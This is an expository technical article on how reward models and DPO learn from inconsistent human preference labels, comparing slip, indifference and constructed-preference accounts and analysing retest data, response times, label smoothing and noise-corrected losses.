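# Training reward models on inconsistent preference labels: noise, indifference and constructed preferences

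## What does a reward model learn from a preference label?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text, usually a language model's response to a prompt. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. The training data therefore consist of preference pairs, in which a rater has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between the two responses' scores predicts the rater's pick. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

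Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about back pain. Answer A is short and recommends walking, while answer B is longer and goes through the possible causes. She picks A today, but picks B when she sees the same pair next week. Such reversals are common. When ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they favoured the same response in only 68% of them. An ordinary preference dataset would not show her change of mind, because she would be asked only once. It would record A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. If she had been asked a week later instead, the labels would be reversed, and training would push the two scores in the opposite direction just as strongly.

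### From a pick to a label

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early paper on training agents from human judgments, had people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour instead of scoring them. It reported that comparisons were easier to give than scores in some domains and equally useful for learning. According to Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of that work, raters could also call two clips equal or say that they could not compare them. The system gave the preferred clip a weight of 100%, or each clip 50% if they tied, and ignored pairs that the rater could not compare.

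Language-model preference datasets usually keep only part of the rater's judgment. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes several ways of collecting that judgment, including a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces the rater to choose a side. He notes that in practice almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" then become the same label. The label also omits any hesitation, the rater's identity and the day she answered, unless someone has kept those in a separate column.

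### From scores to choice probabilities

The label has to meet the scores somewhere, and the usual meeting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the reward gap, which is the score of A minus the score of B, and converts it into a choice probability, the chance that a rater picks A over B on one occasion:

P(A over B) = σ(gap), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

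If the gap is zero, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 50%. As the gap grows, the probability climbs towards 100% without reaching it. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them, and a single score means nothing by itself. When the rater chose A, standard training minimises −log σ(gap), a penalty that is large if the model gave A a low probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

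Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can use this loss without training a separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the usual RLHF objective: raise the average reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference model (the language model as it stood before preference training). For any reward r, the language model that does best on this objective gives response y to prompt x the probability

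π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term is identical for two responses to the same prompt. Since Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, Z(x) cancels, and the reward gap becomes

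gap = β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)].

DPO puts this gap into −log σ(gap) and trains the language model on it directly. It still has a reward model in the sense that the log-ratios act as scores, and it still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, names two approximations behind RLHF. The first is that a score for each response can stand in for preferences between pairs, and the second is that a reward model can generalise to new text. DPO avoids only the second. A doubtful label is therefore no less of a problem under DPO, but it acts on the language model's own probabilities instead of on a separate set of scores.

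### Targets below 1

The loss −log σ(gap) is a special case. Write q for the target, the choice probability towards which training should push the model for a given pair. The general loss is

−q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap).

When q = 1, the second term is zero, leaving the ordinary loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) writes the loss of an existing DPO variant in this form, where q is an estimate of how often people prefer A.

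The slope of the general loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − q. Training stops changing the gap when the slope is zero, which happens when the predicted choice probability σ(gap) equals the target q. The gap is then log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.85 for q = 0.7 and 2.20 for q = 0.9. If the gap is larger than this, training shrinks it. For example, at q = 0.7 and a gap of 2, the predicted probability is 0.88, so the slope is positive and the next training step reduces the gap.

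At q = 1 the slope is σ(gap) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss falls from 0.105 at a gap of 2.2 to 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches a minimum. In DPO, this pushes the probability of the rejected response towards zero relative to that of the chosen one. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the penalty for drifting from the reference model does not prevent this, because an infinite gap requires an infinite log-ratio whatever the value of β. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mentions a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and a variant with a finite target gap could avoid it.

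Targets just below 1 also deserve some suspicion. Moving q from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the optimal gap by 0.44, but moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the gap by 2.40, and moving it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.31. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether a rater would contradict herself once in ten times or once in a hundred, which is hard to know.

The scores of real reward models do not grow without limit, partly because developers stop training early and partly because all pairs share one network. If a dataset contains ten copies of a pair, seven with A chosen and three with B chosen, their ordinary losses add up to exactly ten times the general loss at q = 0.7. Similar pairs with opposite labels have roughly the same effect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general version of this: up to a constant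 and a scaling factor, the Bradley-Terry loss is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the choice probabilities in the data and those the model predicts. If some set of scores can reproduce the data's choice probabilities, minimizing the loss reproduces them. Otherwise, it gives the closest fit available.

The best short answer is probably that a reward model learns how often A beats B in the data. That result holds however the labels were produced, but it depends on plentiful data. If a pair has only one label, A's observed win rate is 0% or 100%, and the model can predict a less extreme probability only by generalising from other pairs. A large enough network trained for long enough can memorise the label instead.

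Nearly everything that developers do about inconsistent labels amounts to changing some part of this expression, which they add up over the pairs in the training set:

w · [−q log σ(gap − m) − (1 − q) log σ(−(gap − m))].

Ordinary training sets the weight w to 1, the margin m to 0 and the target q to 1, and keeps every pair. Soft labels and label smoothing lower q, while noise correction raises it above 1, so it is no longer a probability. Weighting schemes change w, and margin methods change m. Models of ties give "about the same" its own probability, which works like a margin that a response must exceed to count as the winner. Filtering removes pairs without changing the formula.

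### A change of mind does not contradict Bradley-Terry

The rater who compared the back-pain answers can contradict herself without violating the Bradley-Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives one derivation of the model, which assumes that each response has a fixed quality, that random variation with a logistic distribution is added to the difference in quality on each occasion, and that the rater picks A when the result is positive. If A's quality exceeds B's by 0.85, she picks A about 70% of the time. If her answers on separate occasions are independent, she gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, so the model predicts that she will contradict herself on 42% of such pairs.

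Some combinations of choice probabilities would contradict the model. If raters pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the score gaps add up to 1.69, so A should beat C in about 84% of comparisons. If raters instead chose A and C equally often, no set of scores would fit all three numbers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, among the known violations, and traces them to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Choice probabilities that change with the frame (the wording, order, interface or context in which the rater sees the comparison) are a separate problem, because the score depends only on the prompt and the response and so can't reflect the frame.

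### Slips, indifference and preferences made on the spot

Bradley-Terry leaves open where the randomness comes from. There are at least three plausible accounts.

On the noise reading, the rater has a stable preference but sometimes reports it wrongly, as when someone who always drinks black coffee presses the button for milk. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the standard model, in which the recorded label reverses the real preference with probability ε, the flip rate. In the paper, the real preference is itself drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, so the label depends on two random draws. If the true probability of preferring A is 0.9 and the flip rate is 0.1, A is chosen in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of labels. A true probability of 0.82 with no flips would give the same percentage.

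Under the indifference interpretation, the rater has no stable preference. They do not care which response wins, but the form requires an answer, so they choose arbitrarily, as people do between two identical cartons of milk.

If preferences are constructed, the rater has no settled preference beforehand and forms one while answering, based on whatever the situation makes prominent. A tenant choosing between a flat near work and one with a garden may sincerely favour the first after a slow commute and the second on a warm Sunday.

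Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, and they found answers that seem to fit each account. Their examples are ratings from 0 to 100, not choices between two responses. One annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which looks like careless reading. Another rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A third gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers inferred these causes from the content and could be wrong in any single case. For example, the annotator might have entered the greeting scores by mistake.

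Different causes can produce the same pattern of labels, which is a problem for training. Suppose a rater chooses A over B 70% of the time. She may firmly prefer A but slip three times in ten, she may prefer brevity on seven days in ten and thoroughness on the rest, or she may be indifferent and tend to click the left-hand box, where A appears. A developer who knew the cause would want a wide reward gap for the firm preference and none for the habit of clicking left. For the preference that varies by day, a gap of 0.85 may be about right. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly concede that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that figure as a weak preference can be defensible. They object to doing so where no preference exists, or where the choice varies with surface wording or presentation order.

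### One inconsistent person or several who disagree

A 70% share for A can also arise when every rater is consistent. In one group of 100 raters, 70 always pick A and 30 always pick B. In another, every rater picks A 70% of the time. A label from a random member is A with probability 0.7 in both groups, so one label per pair is not enough to tell the groups apart. Hiring more raters does not help, because ten labels from ten different people average seven for A and three for B in either group.

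This distinction affects what a developer should do. If people disagree consistently, the developer could give each of them a model that suits them, or decide openly whose view should prevail. If people waver, they may have no stable preferences to personalise a model to. Some apparent disagreement arises because annotators interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive, though both apply their own meaning consistently.

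Soft labels often combine disagreement between people with inconsistency within each person. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes estimating the soft label from several people's votes, so a value of 0.7 may reflect either or both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that when raters' preferences differ, even a large number of pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences among them, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

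Asking each person a second time distinguishes the two groups of 100. Everyone in the first group repeats their earlier pick, while 58% of the second group do if the two occasions are independent. Few datasets allow this check. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same annotator rarely rates the same output twice.

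## Can repeated answers show why a rater was inconsistent?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten raters to compare answers a second time, without showing them their earlier choices. The raters were ChatGPT users, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. In each pair, one answer drew on personal details about the rater, such as hobbies and recent events, and the other did not. Raters chose from five options, ranging from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

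The raters had originally picked a winner in all 75 repeated comparisons, and they made the same choice again in 51 (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first answered "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had first answered "slightly better" (58.6%).

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the 75 comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval for overall agreement would run from about 57% to 78%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied the comparisons. Choosing by coin toss would produce 17 or more matches in the 29 "slightly better" pairs about 23% of the time, so the raters may have had no lasting preference in those pairs. The difference between "much" and "slightly" could also be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction.

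Some of the 24 disagreements may also be ties rather than reversals. In the paper, agreement means that the rater preferred the same response in both sessions, so answering "about the same" in the second session presumably counts as disagreement. In the full dataset, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. If ties were equally common in the second session, 13 or 14 of the disagreements would be ties and only about ten would be reversals. Agreement among the remaining comparisons would then be about 83%.

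The pairs were also atypical, because a language model screened 100 candidates per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences that the personal details could explain. Participants judged answers to their own questions, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to other people's. After only three days, participants could also remember their earlier choices, which would raise agreement.

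Ghafouri and colleagues did something close to another retest using PRISM, a dataset in which people talked with language models and scored individual responses on a 100-point scale. In 683 cases, one person had scored two nearly identical items, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those cases (20%). A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher rate, about 55% of 43,933 cases, but it seems to match only the prompts, so the responses may have deserved different scores. Neither rate can be converted into retest agreement for preference pairs, because a response's score can drop by 20 points and still be higher than the other response's score.

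### What 68% agreement implies

Suppose first that the noise reading is correct for every pair, with the same flip rate ε throughout and independent slips. Two answers match if both are right or both are flipped:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Agreement of 68% implies a flip rate (ε) of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The confidence interval for agreement, 57% to 78%, corresponds to flip rates of 31% to 13%. Leaving out the hypothetical ties would lower the estimated flip rate to about 9%.

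Now suppose that raters have firm preferences in 36% of pairs, which they always report correctly, and toss a coin in the other 64%. They give the same answer twice in all of the firm pairs and, on average, half of the others, so agreement is again 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. A developer who assumes that raters have a preference in every pair but sometimes misreport it would conclude that a fifth of the labels are wrong, when in fact raters have no preference in almost two thirds of the pairs.

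The two accounts also imply different limits on a reward model's accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, and compares this with the raters' retest agreement of 73.9%. On the slip account, that agreement implies a flip rate of 15%, so a model that predicted every real preference correctly would match 85% of the labels. If raters instead have firm preferences on some pairs and toss a coin on the rest, the best possible model would match only 73.9%. The reward model might therefore have almost no room to improve, or about 12 percentage points.

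Asking a third time does not show whether a rater slipped or tossed a coin. If the software shuffles the order of the responses and nobody knows which one is better, the developer can only count how many answers match. Three answers to a two-way choice either all match or split two to one. A unanimous set contains three matching pairs of answers, and a split set contains one. If any two answers match with probability 0.68 and u is the share of unanimous sets, then 3 × 0.68 = 3u + (1 − u), which gives u = 0.52 whatever produced the answers. Calculating each case directly gives the same result, since slips give 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, and firm preferences with coin tosses give 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52.

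A fourth answer does help, because the two accounts then predict different patterns:

| Pattern of four answers | Slips in 20% of answers | 36% firm preferences, 64% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| All four match | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 24% |

A developer would need about 150 pairs, each judged four times by the same person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 24% at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting four judgments per pair is feasible for a study but expensive for a whole training set.

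Too many two-two splits would show that one flip rate doesn't fit all pairs, but wouldn't rule out noise. Raters may slip more often on difficult pairs, and a pair with a flip rate of 50% gives the same pattern of answers as a coin toss. With enough repetitions, a developer could measure each pair's choice probability precisely, but still wouldn't know its cause.

### Seven wins out of ten

The same difficulty appears when a developer collects repeated answers about one pair. Suppose a rater judges the pair ten times and picks A seven times. The chance of exactly seven wins is 27% if the rater firmly prefers A but has a flip rate of 30%. It is also 27% if the rater makes no slips and has a real choice probability of 0.7. Every possible win count has the same probability under both explanations, so no analysis of the count can separate them.

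The rater could also be indifferent. Someone choosing at random would have a 17% chance of picking A at least seven times in ten judgments, and a 34% chance of picking one response or the other at least seven times. The 95% confidence interval for the probability that she chooses A runs from about 35% to 93%, so after ten judgments the developer can't even be sure which response she tends to prefer.

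Perhaps the developer then notices that five of the judgments used one wording of the question and five used another. A won all five under the first wording and two of five under the second. This is only weak evidence that the preference depends on how the question is framed, because if wording made no difference, distributing the seven wins at random over the ten judgments would produce a split this uneven one time in six. The same win rates with 20 judgments per wording, 20 wins under one and eight under the other, would be convincing.

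High agreement can mislead as well. A rater who doesn't care about the responses might always click the one on the left. If the software keeps both responses in the same places on the retest, her agreement is 100%, and she appears to have firm preferences. If it shuffles them each time, her agreement falls to about 50%. If it always swaps them on the retest, her agreement is 0%.

### Swapped order, ties and reworded questions

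Repeating pairs with the order of the responses swapped can show how often raters decide by position, which plain repetition can't. Suppose raters decide some pairs by content, some by position and the rest by chance. A developer can repeat one random set of pairs in the original order and another in the swapped order, then measure how often raters choose the same response again. The difference between the two agreement rates estimates the share of pairs that raters decide by position. If agreement is 68% in the original order and 60% in the swapped order, the estimated share is 8%.

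A rater who passes this test could still be judging the wrong thing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a GPT-5.2 judge chose the same response in both orders for 226 of 291 pairs, but matched the human choice in only 60% of those 226.

Letting raters choose a tie addresses indifference more directly. A rater who finds two responses equally good no longer has to pick a winner, and if she calls them equal again a week later, she is plausibly indifferent. The three-day retest cannot show whether raters repeat their ties, because they didn't initially rate any of its 75 comparisons as a tie. Raters may also choose a tie because they haven't read the responses, and a rater whose reasons happen to balance one day might pick a winner the next.

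The wording of the option also matters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge", which means something different from "about the same". A rater without medical training may be unable to say which of two answers about drug interactions is better without believing that they are equal. They note that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Forced choices in preference data probably also hide raters who don't know which answer is better.

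Testing whether a rater constructs preferences while answering requires deliberately changing how the question is framed. One way is to ask about the same pair of responses at least twice in each of two equivalent wordings. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the rater chooses the first response under each wording. Average agreement between two answers to the same wording exceeds agreement across wordings by (p₁ − p₂)². If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.4, agreement averages 76% within a wording and 40% across wordings. Neither slips at a constant rate nor coin tosses would produce this difference.

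Unless the rater answers each wording more than once, a developer who sees different answers to two wordings cannot know whether the rater would also have answered the same wording differently. This limits the evidence from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found large differences between its ratings of equivalent prompts, but its annotators never rated an identical prompt twice.

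It is also hard to reword a question without changing its meaning. The paper gives "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as an acceptable pair. Its example of an unacceptable change is adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy, which introduces a second criterion. The paper also lists a change from "harmfulness" to "dangerous" as acceptable, which seems doubtful because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. A rater who answers those two versions differently may have a stable view of each.

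### What response times add

The time a rater takes may indicate how close the choice was. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies the drift-diffusion model, a psychological model of decisions, to preference learning. After taking in the two options, the rater accumulates evidence. Random noise moves the evidence up and down, but on average it drifts at speed μ, which is the difference in how much she values the options. She picks A when the evidence reaches a threshold +a, and B when it reaches −a. A cautious rater has a high threshold. The model implies that

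P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ)),

mean decision time = (a / μ) · tanh(aμ), or a² if μ = 0.

Here tanh(aμ) is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 2aμ. Choices alone therefore determine the product of caution and preference strength, but not either factor separately. Decision times make it possible to separate them, because dividing the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) by the average decision time gives μ / a.

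Two raters might both pick A 70% of the time. A careful rater with a = 1 sees little difference between the responses (μ = 0.42) and takes 0.94 units of time on average. A hasty rater with a = 0.39 has a much clearer preference (μ = 1.10) but takes only 0.14 units. If the hasty rater were as cautious as the careful one, she would pick A 90% of the time. Her inconsistency fits the noise reading fairly well, because she has a preference but reports it unreliably.

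Response times are less useful for recognising indifference. At the same level of caution, a rater with no preference takes 1.00 unit on average, compared with 0.94 for the rater who picks A 70% of the time. A developer would need many measurements to detect this difference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that decision times improved estimates mainly when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. Unfortunately, weak preferences are a common source of inconsistent answers.

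A preference that depends on the situation can also produce quick answers. Suppose a rater strongly favours A on seven days out of ten (μ = 2.3) and B equally strongly on the other three (μ = −2.3). With a = 1, she picks A about 70% of the time and takes only 0.43 time units on average. Short times suggest that she did not find the choice close on any given day. They don't show whether she was careless, had different reasons on different days, or clicked without caring about the result.

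*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which people differ in the direction and strength of their preferences. Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer A (μ = 0.3) and 20% strongly prefer B (μ = −2), all with a threshold of 1. Raters then choose A 52% of the time, although their average preference favours B. The paper shows that response times can recover the average even if each anonymous rater answers only once. The same mathematics should apply to one person whose preference varies between occasions. However, the paper's main results assume that all raters share one threshold. If some raters have lower thresholds because they are hasty, a developer using this method would mistake their speed for strong preferences.

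Response times are also hard to use in practice. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record them, as Echenique and colleagues observe. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that in language tasks the time spent taking in the options may depend on the text, and their own preference experiment on real data uses images. Two 400-word answers take longer to read than two 40-word answers, however easy the choice is. A developer would have to subtract this reading time before interpreting the rest, which is hard because raters read at different speeds and skip different parts.

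### How far can the content identify the cause?

Ghafouri and colleagues combine consistency tests with a judgment about the material people rated. Their taxonomy has four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real preference but has to answer anyway. A constructed preference is what the construction reading describes. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the rating process, such as inattention or confusion about the scale, and corresponds roughly to the noise reading. The fourth category is a genuine preference, which may still be somewhat unsettled.

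The paper proposes checking whether an annotator answers consistently over time, across equivalent wordings, in both presentation orders and on different items that concern the same value. The cheapest version repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In the paper's example, 500 extra annotations at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to notice someone who answers almost at random but too few to measure anyone's consistency accurately. For preference pairs, 20 repeats give a standard error of about ten percentage points at 68% agreement. The researchers acknowledge that repetition alone cannot distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

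They therefore examined the content of 44 cases from PRISM. In each case, one annotator had scored exactly the same prompt and response from the same model on different occasions, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The classifications followed the type of content closely:

| Type of content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
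| Generic, such as greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that the taxonomy captures meaningful distinctions. But they used content type to classify the cases, so the pattern largely results from their method. They coded each case for content type, response quality, score pattern, whether the possible criteria conflicted, and whether a stable preference was plausible. Only the score pattern describes what the annotator did, while the other four codes are the researchers' judgments about the prompt and response. Someone who knew only the content type could reproduce 38 of the 44 classifications by calling every generic or factual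 case a non-attitude and every other case a constructed preference.

The scores barely distinguish the two categories. The average difference between repeated scores was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. One annotator gave 100 and 50 to a polite reply to a thank-you message, and the researchers called this a non-attitude. In another case with scores of 100 and 50, a user asked for a story about chicken and dumplings and the model replied with advice on planning a cookbook. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the advice could seem helpful or could seem to ignore the request. Both classifications are reasonable, but the scores give no basis for treating the cases differently.

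There is also a tension between how they treat obvious failures and obvious successes. When an annotator scored a response that merely repeated the prompt 91 and then 50, they inferred confusion or inattention. When an annotator scored a correct explanation of geocaching rules 89 and then 15, they inferred that the person had no attitude. It is equally natural to suppose that the annotator thought the answer was good and entered the 15 by mistake. The case for noise is arguably strongest on factual questions, where most people would agree about which answers are good, so some of the 57% may be mistaken entries.

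The researchers respond to the charge of inattention by saying that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. That makes general carelessness less likely, but attentive people still make occasional mistakes. They also concede that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical scores. Because the researchers selected only cases in which the scores had changed, 57% is not an estimate of how often annotators have no preference.

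Scores of single responses have a further problem, because a rater's standard for using the scale can change even if her opinion of the response doesn't. She might give a greeting 50 one day because it is unremarkable and 100 another day because nothing is wrong with it. If she compared two greetings directly, the change in standard would affect both and might not change her choice. The PRISM results show that people's scores can be very unstable, but not how often the same people would reverse a choice between two responses.

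### Where non-attitudes belong

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. Ghafouri and colleagues trace it to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that the same person's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

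For preference pairs, a non-attitude fits best under the indifference reading, though it isn't quite the same as finding two responses equally good. A rater who has compared two recipes and would happily cook either has reached a view, and a reward gap of zero describes it well. A rater who can't judge two legal arguments hasn't formed a view, so her pick between them is no evidence about how large the gap should be. The paper's formal notation doesn't distinguish these cases, since its only options are that a person prefers one response, prefers the other, or has no genuine preference.

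Indifference is harder to distinguish from constructed preferences. On one account that the paper cites, people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If these considerations are evenly balanced, the answers look like coin tosses even though the person has a reason each time. The paper accepts that the two categories overlap strongly and relies on the content to separate them. Asking the question several times in each of several wordings would depend less on the researchers' opinions. If one wording moves the rater towards A every time, her preferences are better described as constructed. If her answers stay close to 50–50 under every wording, indifference is probably the better description.

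## If inconsistent answers are slips, which loss functions correct them?

Suppose that a developer accepts the noise reading. The random-flip model described earlier gives every label the same flip rate ε, whatever the two responses contain, and assumes that ε is below one half. If p is the real choice probability for A, the share of labels that favour A is

s = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Flips pull this share towards 50%. At a flip rate of 20%, a real choice probability of 100% produces a share of 80%, and 83% produces 70%. Ordinary training reproduces the shares in the data, so its reward gaps will be too narrow. A developer who knows ε can solve for p:

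p = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The two standard ways to include ε in the loss both start from this model. Label smoothing narrows the reward gaps even further, while noise correction widens them.

### Label smoothing

Smoothing replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε. If the rater picked A, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap),

and if she picked B, the two weights change places. Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in a 2023 note, under the name conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues mention that another group trained separate reward models with it and reported better results on noisy data than ordinary RLHF.

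The average target under ordinary training already reflects a rater's slips, so smoothing each target to 1 − ε counts them twice. Suppose a rater firmly prefers response A to response B and slips 20% of the time, so that each label is correct with probability 0.8. Of ten labels for the pair, about eight will favour A and two will favour B, which makes the average target for A 0.8 without smoothing. Smoothing moves each of the ten targets towards the middle, and the average falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

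The derivation in Chowdhury and colleagues helps to explain the mismatch. The exact way to fit the random-flip model is to maximise the probability of the labels, which means minimising

−log[(1 − ε)σ(gap) + εσ(−gap)].

The smoothed loss is never smaller than this exact loss, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. An upper bound can work well in place of an awkward loss when the two stay close, but these two are equal at a gap of zero and soon diverge as the gap widens. With ε = 0.2 and a gap of 5 in favour of the chosen response, the exact loss is 0.23 and the smoothed loss is 1.01. Smoothing therefore penalises wide gaps that the random-flip model would allow.

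### Noise correction

Chowdhury and colleagues instead choose the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Write L(A) for the ordinary loss when the label favours A, and L(B) for the ordinary loss when it favours B. The corrected losses C(A) and C(B) have to satisfy

(1 − ε)C(A) + εC(B) = L(A),

(1 − ε)C(B) + εC(A) = L(B).

The left side of the first equation is the average corrected loss when the rater really chose A and the label flips with probability ε. The right side is the loss that a clean label would have given. Solving the two equations gives

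C(A) = [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε),

and the same expression with A and B exchanged for C(B). Chowdhury and colleagues call DPO with this loss robust DPO, and point out that the formula also works for separate reward models. With ε = 0.2, it sets the target to 1.33 for a label that favours A and −0.33 for a label that favours B, although the average over many labels can still be a probability.

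Correction strengthens the push from every label, so a flipped label moves the model further in the wrong direction than it would under ordinary training. At a gap of zero, an ordinary label pushes the gap towards its winner with a strength of 0.5, the size of the slope. Smoothing reduces this to 0.3 and correction raises it to 0.83. If 80% of the labels are right, the net push towards the response the rater really prefers is 0.3 under ordinary training, 0.18 under smoothing and 0.5 under correction. The net push under correction therefore matches the push from clean labels.

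The table shows the result of each loss for a pair in which A wins 70% of the labels, again with ε = 0.2. The last column is for a language model trained on the resulting rewards with a drift penalty of β = 0.1. Fully optimizing that objective multiplies the model's odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap / β).

| Loss | Average target | Reward gap | Change in the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
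| Label smoothing | 0.62 | 0.49 | × 130 |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.85 | × 4,800 |
| Noise correction | 0.83 | 1.61 | × 9.8 million |

All three losses rank A above B, as they would for any share above 50%, but they differ a lot in how strongly the language model should favour A. If the random-flip model is right and ε is known, correction recovers the real choice probability of 0.83, and smoothing moves the estimate away from it.

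Correction has a price in data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of preference pairs. The first factor is 1.67 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of n, a developer needs 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to obtain the same guarantee, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. This clean form of the result applies to models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. For a general neural network, the bound has an extra term that does not vanish as the data grow.

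### When the corrected gap is infinite

Under the random-flip model, even the firmest preference produces a minority share of ε. If the minority share in the data is smaller than ε, the corrected target exceeds 1 and is not a valid probability. For the pair above, 30% of the labels favour B. Setting ε to 0.3 gives a target of 1, which only an infinite reward gap can reach. Setting it to 0.35 gives a target of 1.17, and the loss falls without limit as the gap grows.

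This can easily happen by chance. If a rater firmly prefers A but slips 20% of the time, ten labels will contain fewer than two slips in 38% of cases, leaving a minority smaller than ε = 0.2. The problem is worse in most preference datasets, which have one label per pair and so no minority. At the same ε, the corrected loss for a single label is about −3.3 at a gap of 10 and −6.7 at a gap of 20. Ordinary training also keeps widening the gap on such a pair, but its gradient shrinks towards zero, whereas the gradient of the corrected loss never falls below 0.33 in magnitude.

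In practice, early stopping and conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap, as they do in ordinary training. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that the parameters stay within a fixed range, but a network that memorises individual labels has no such bound.

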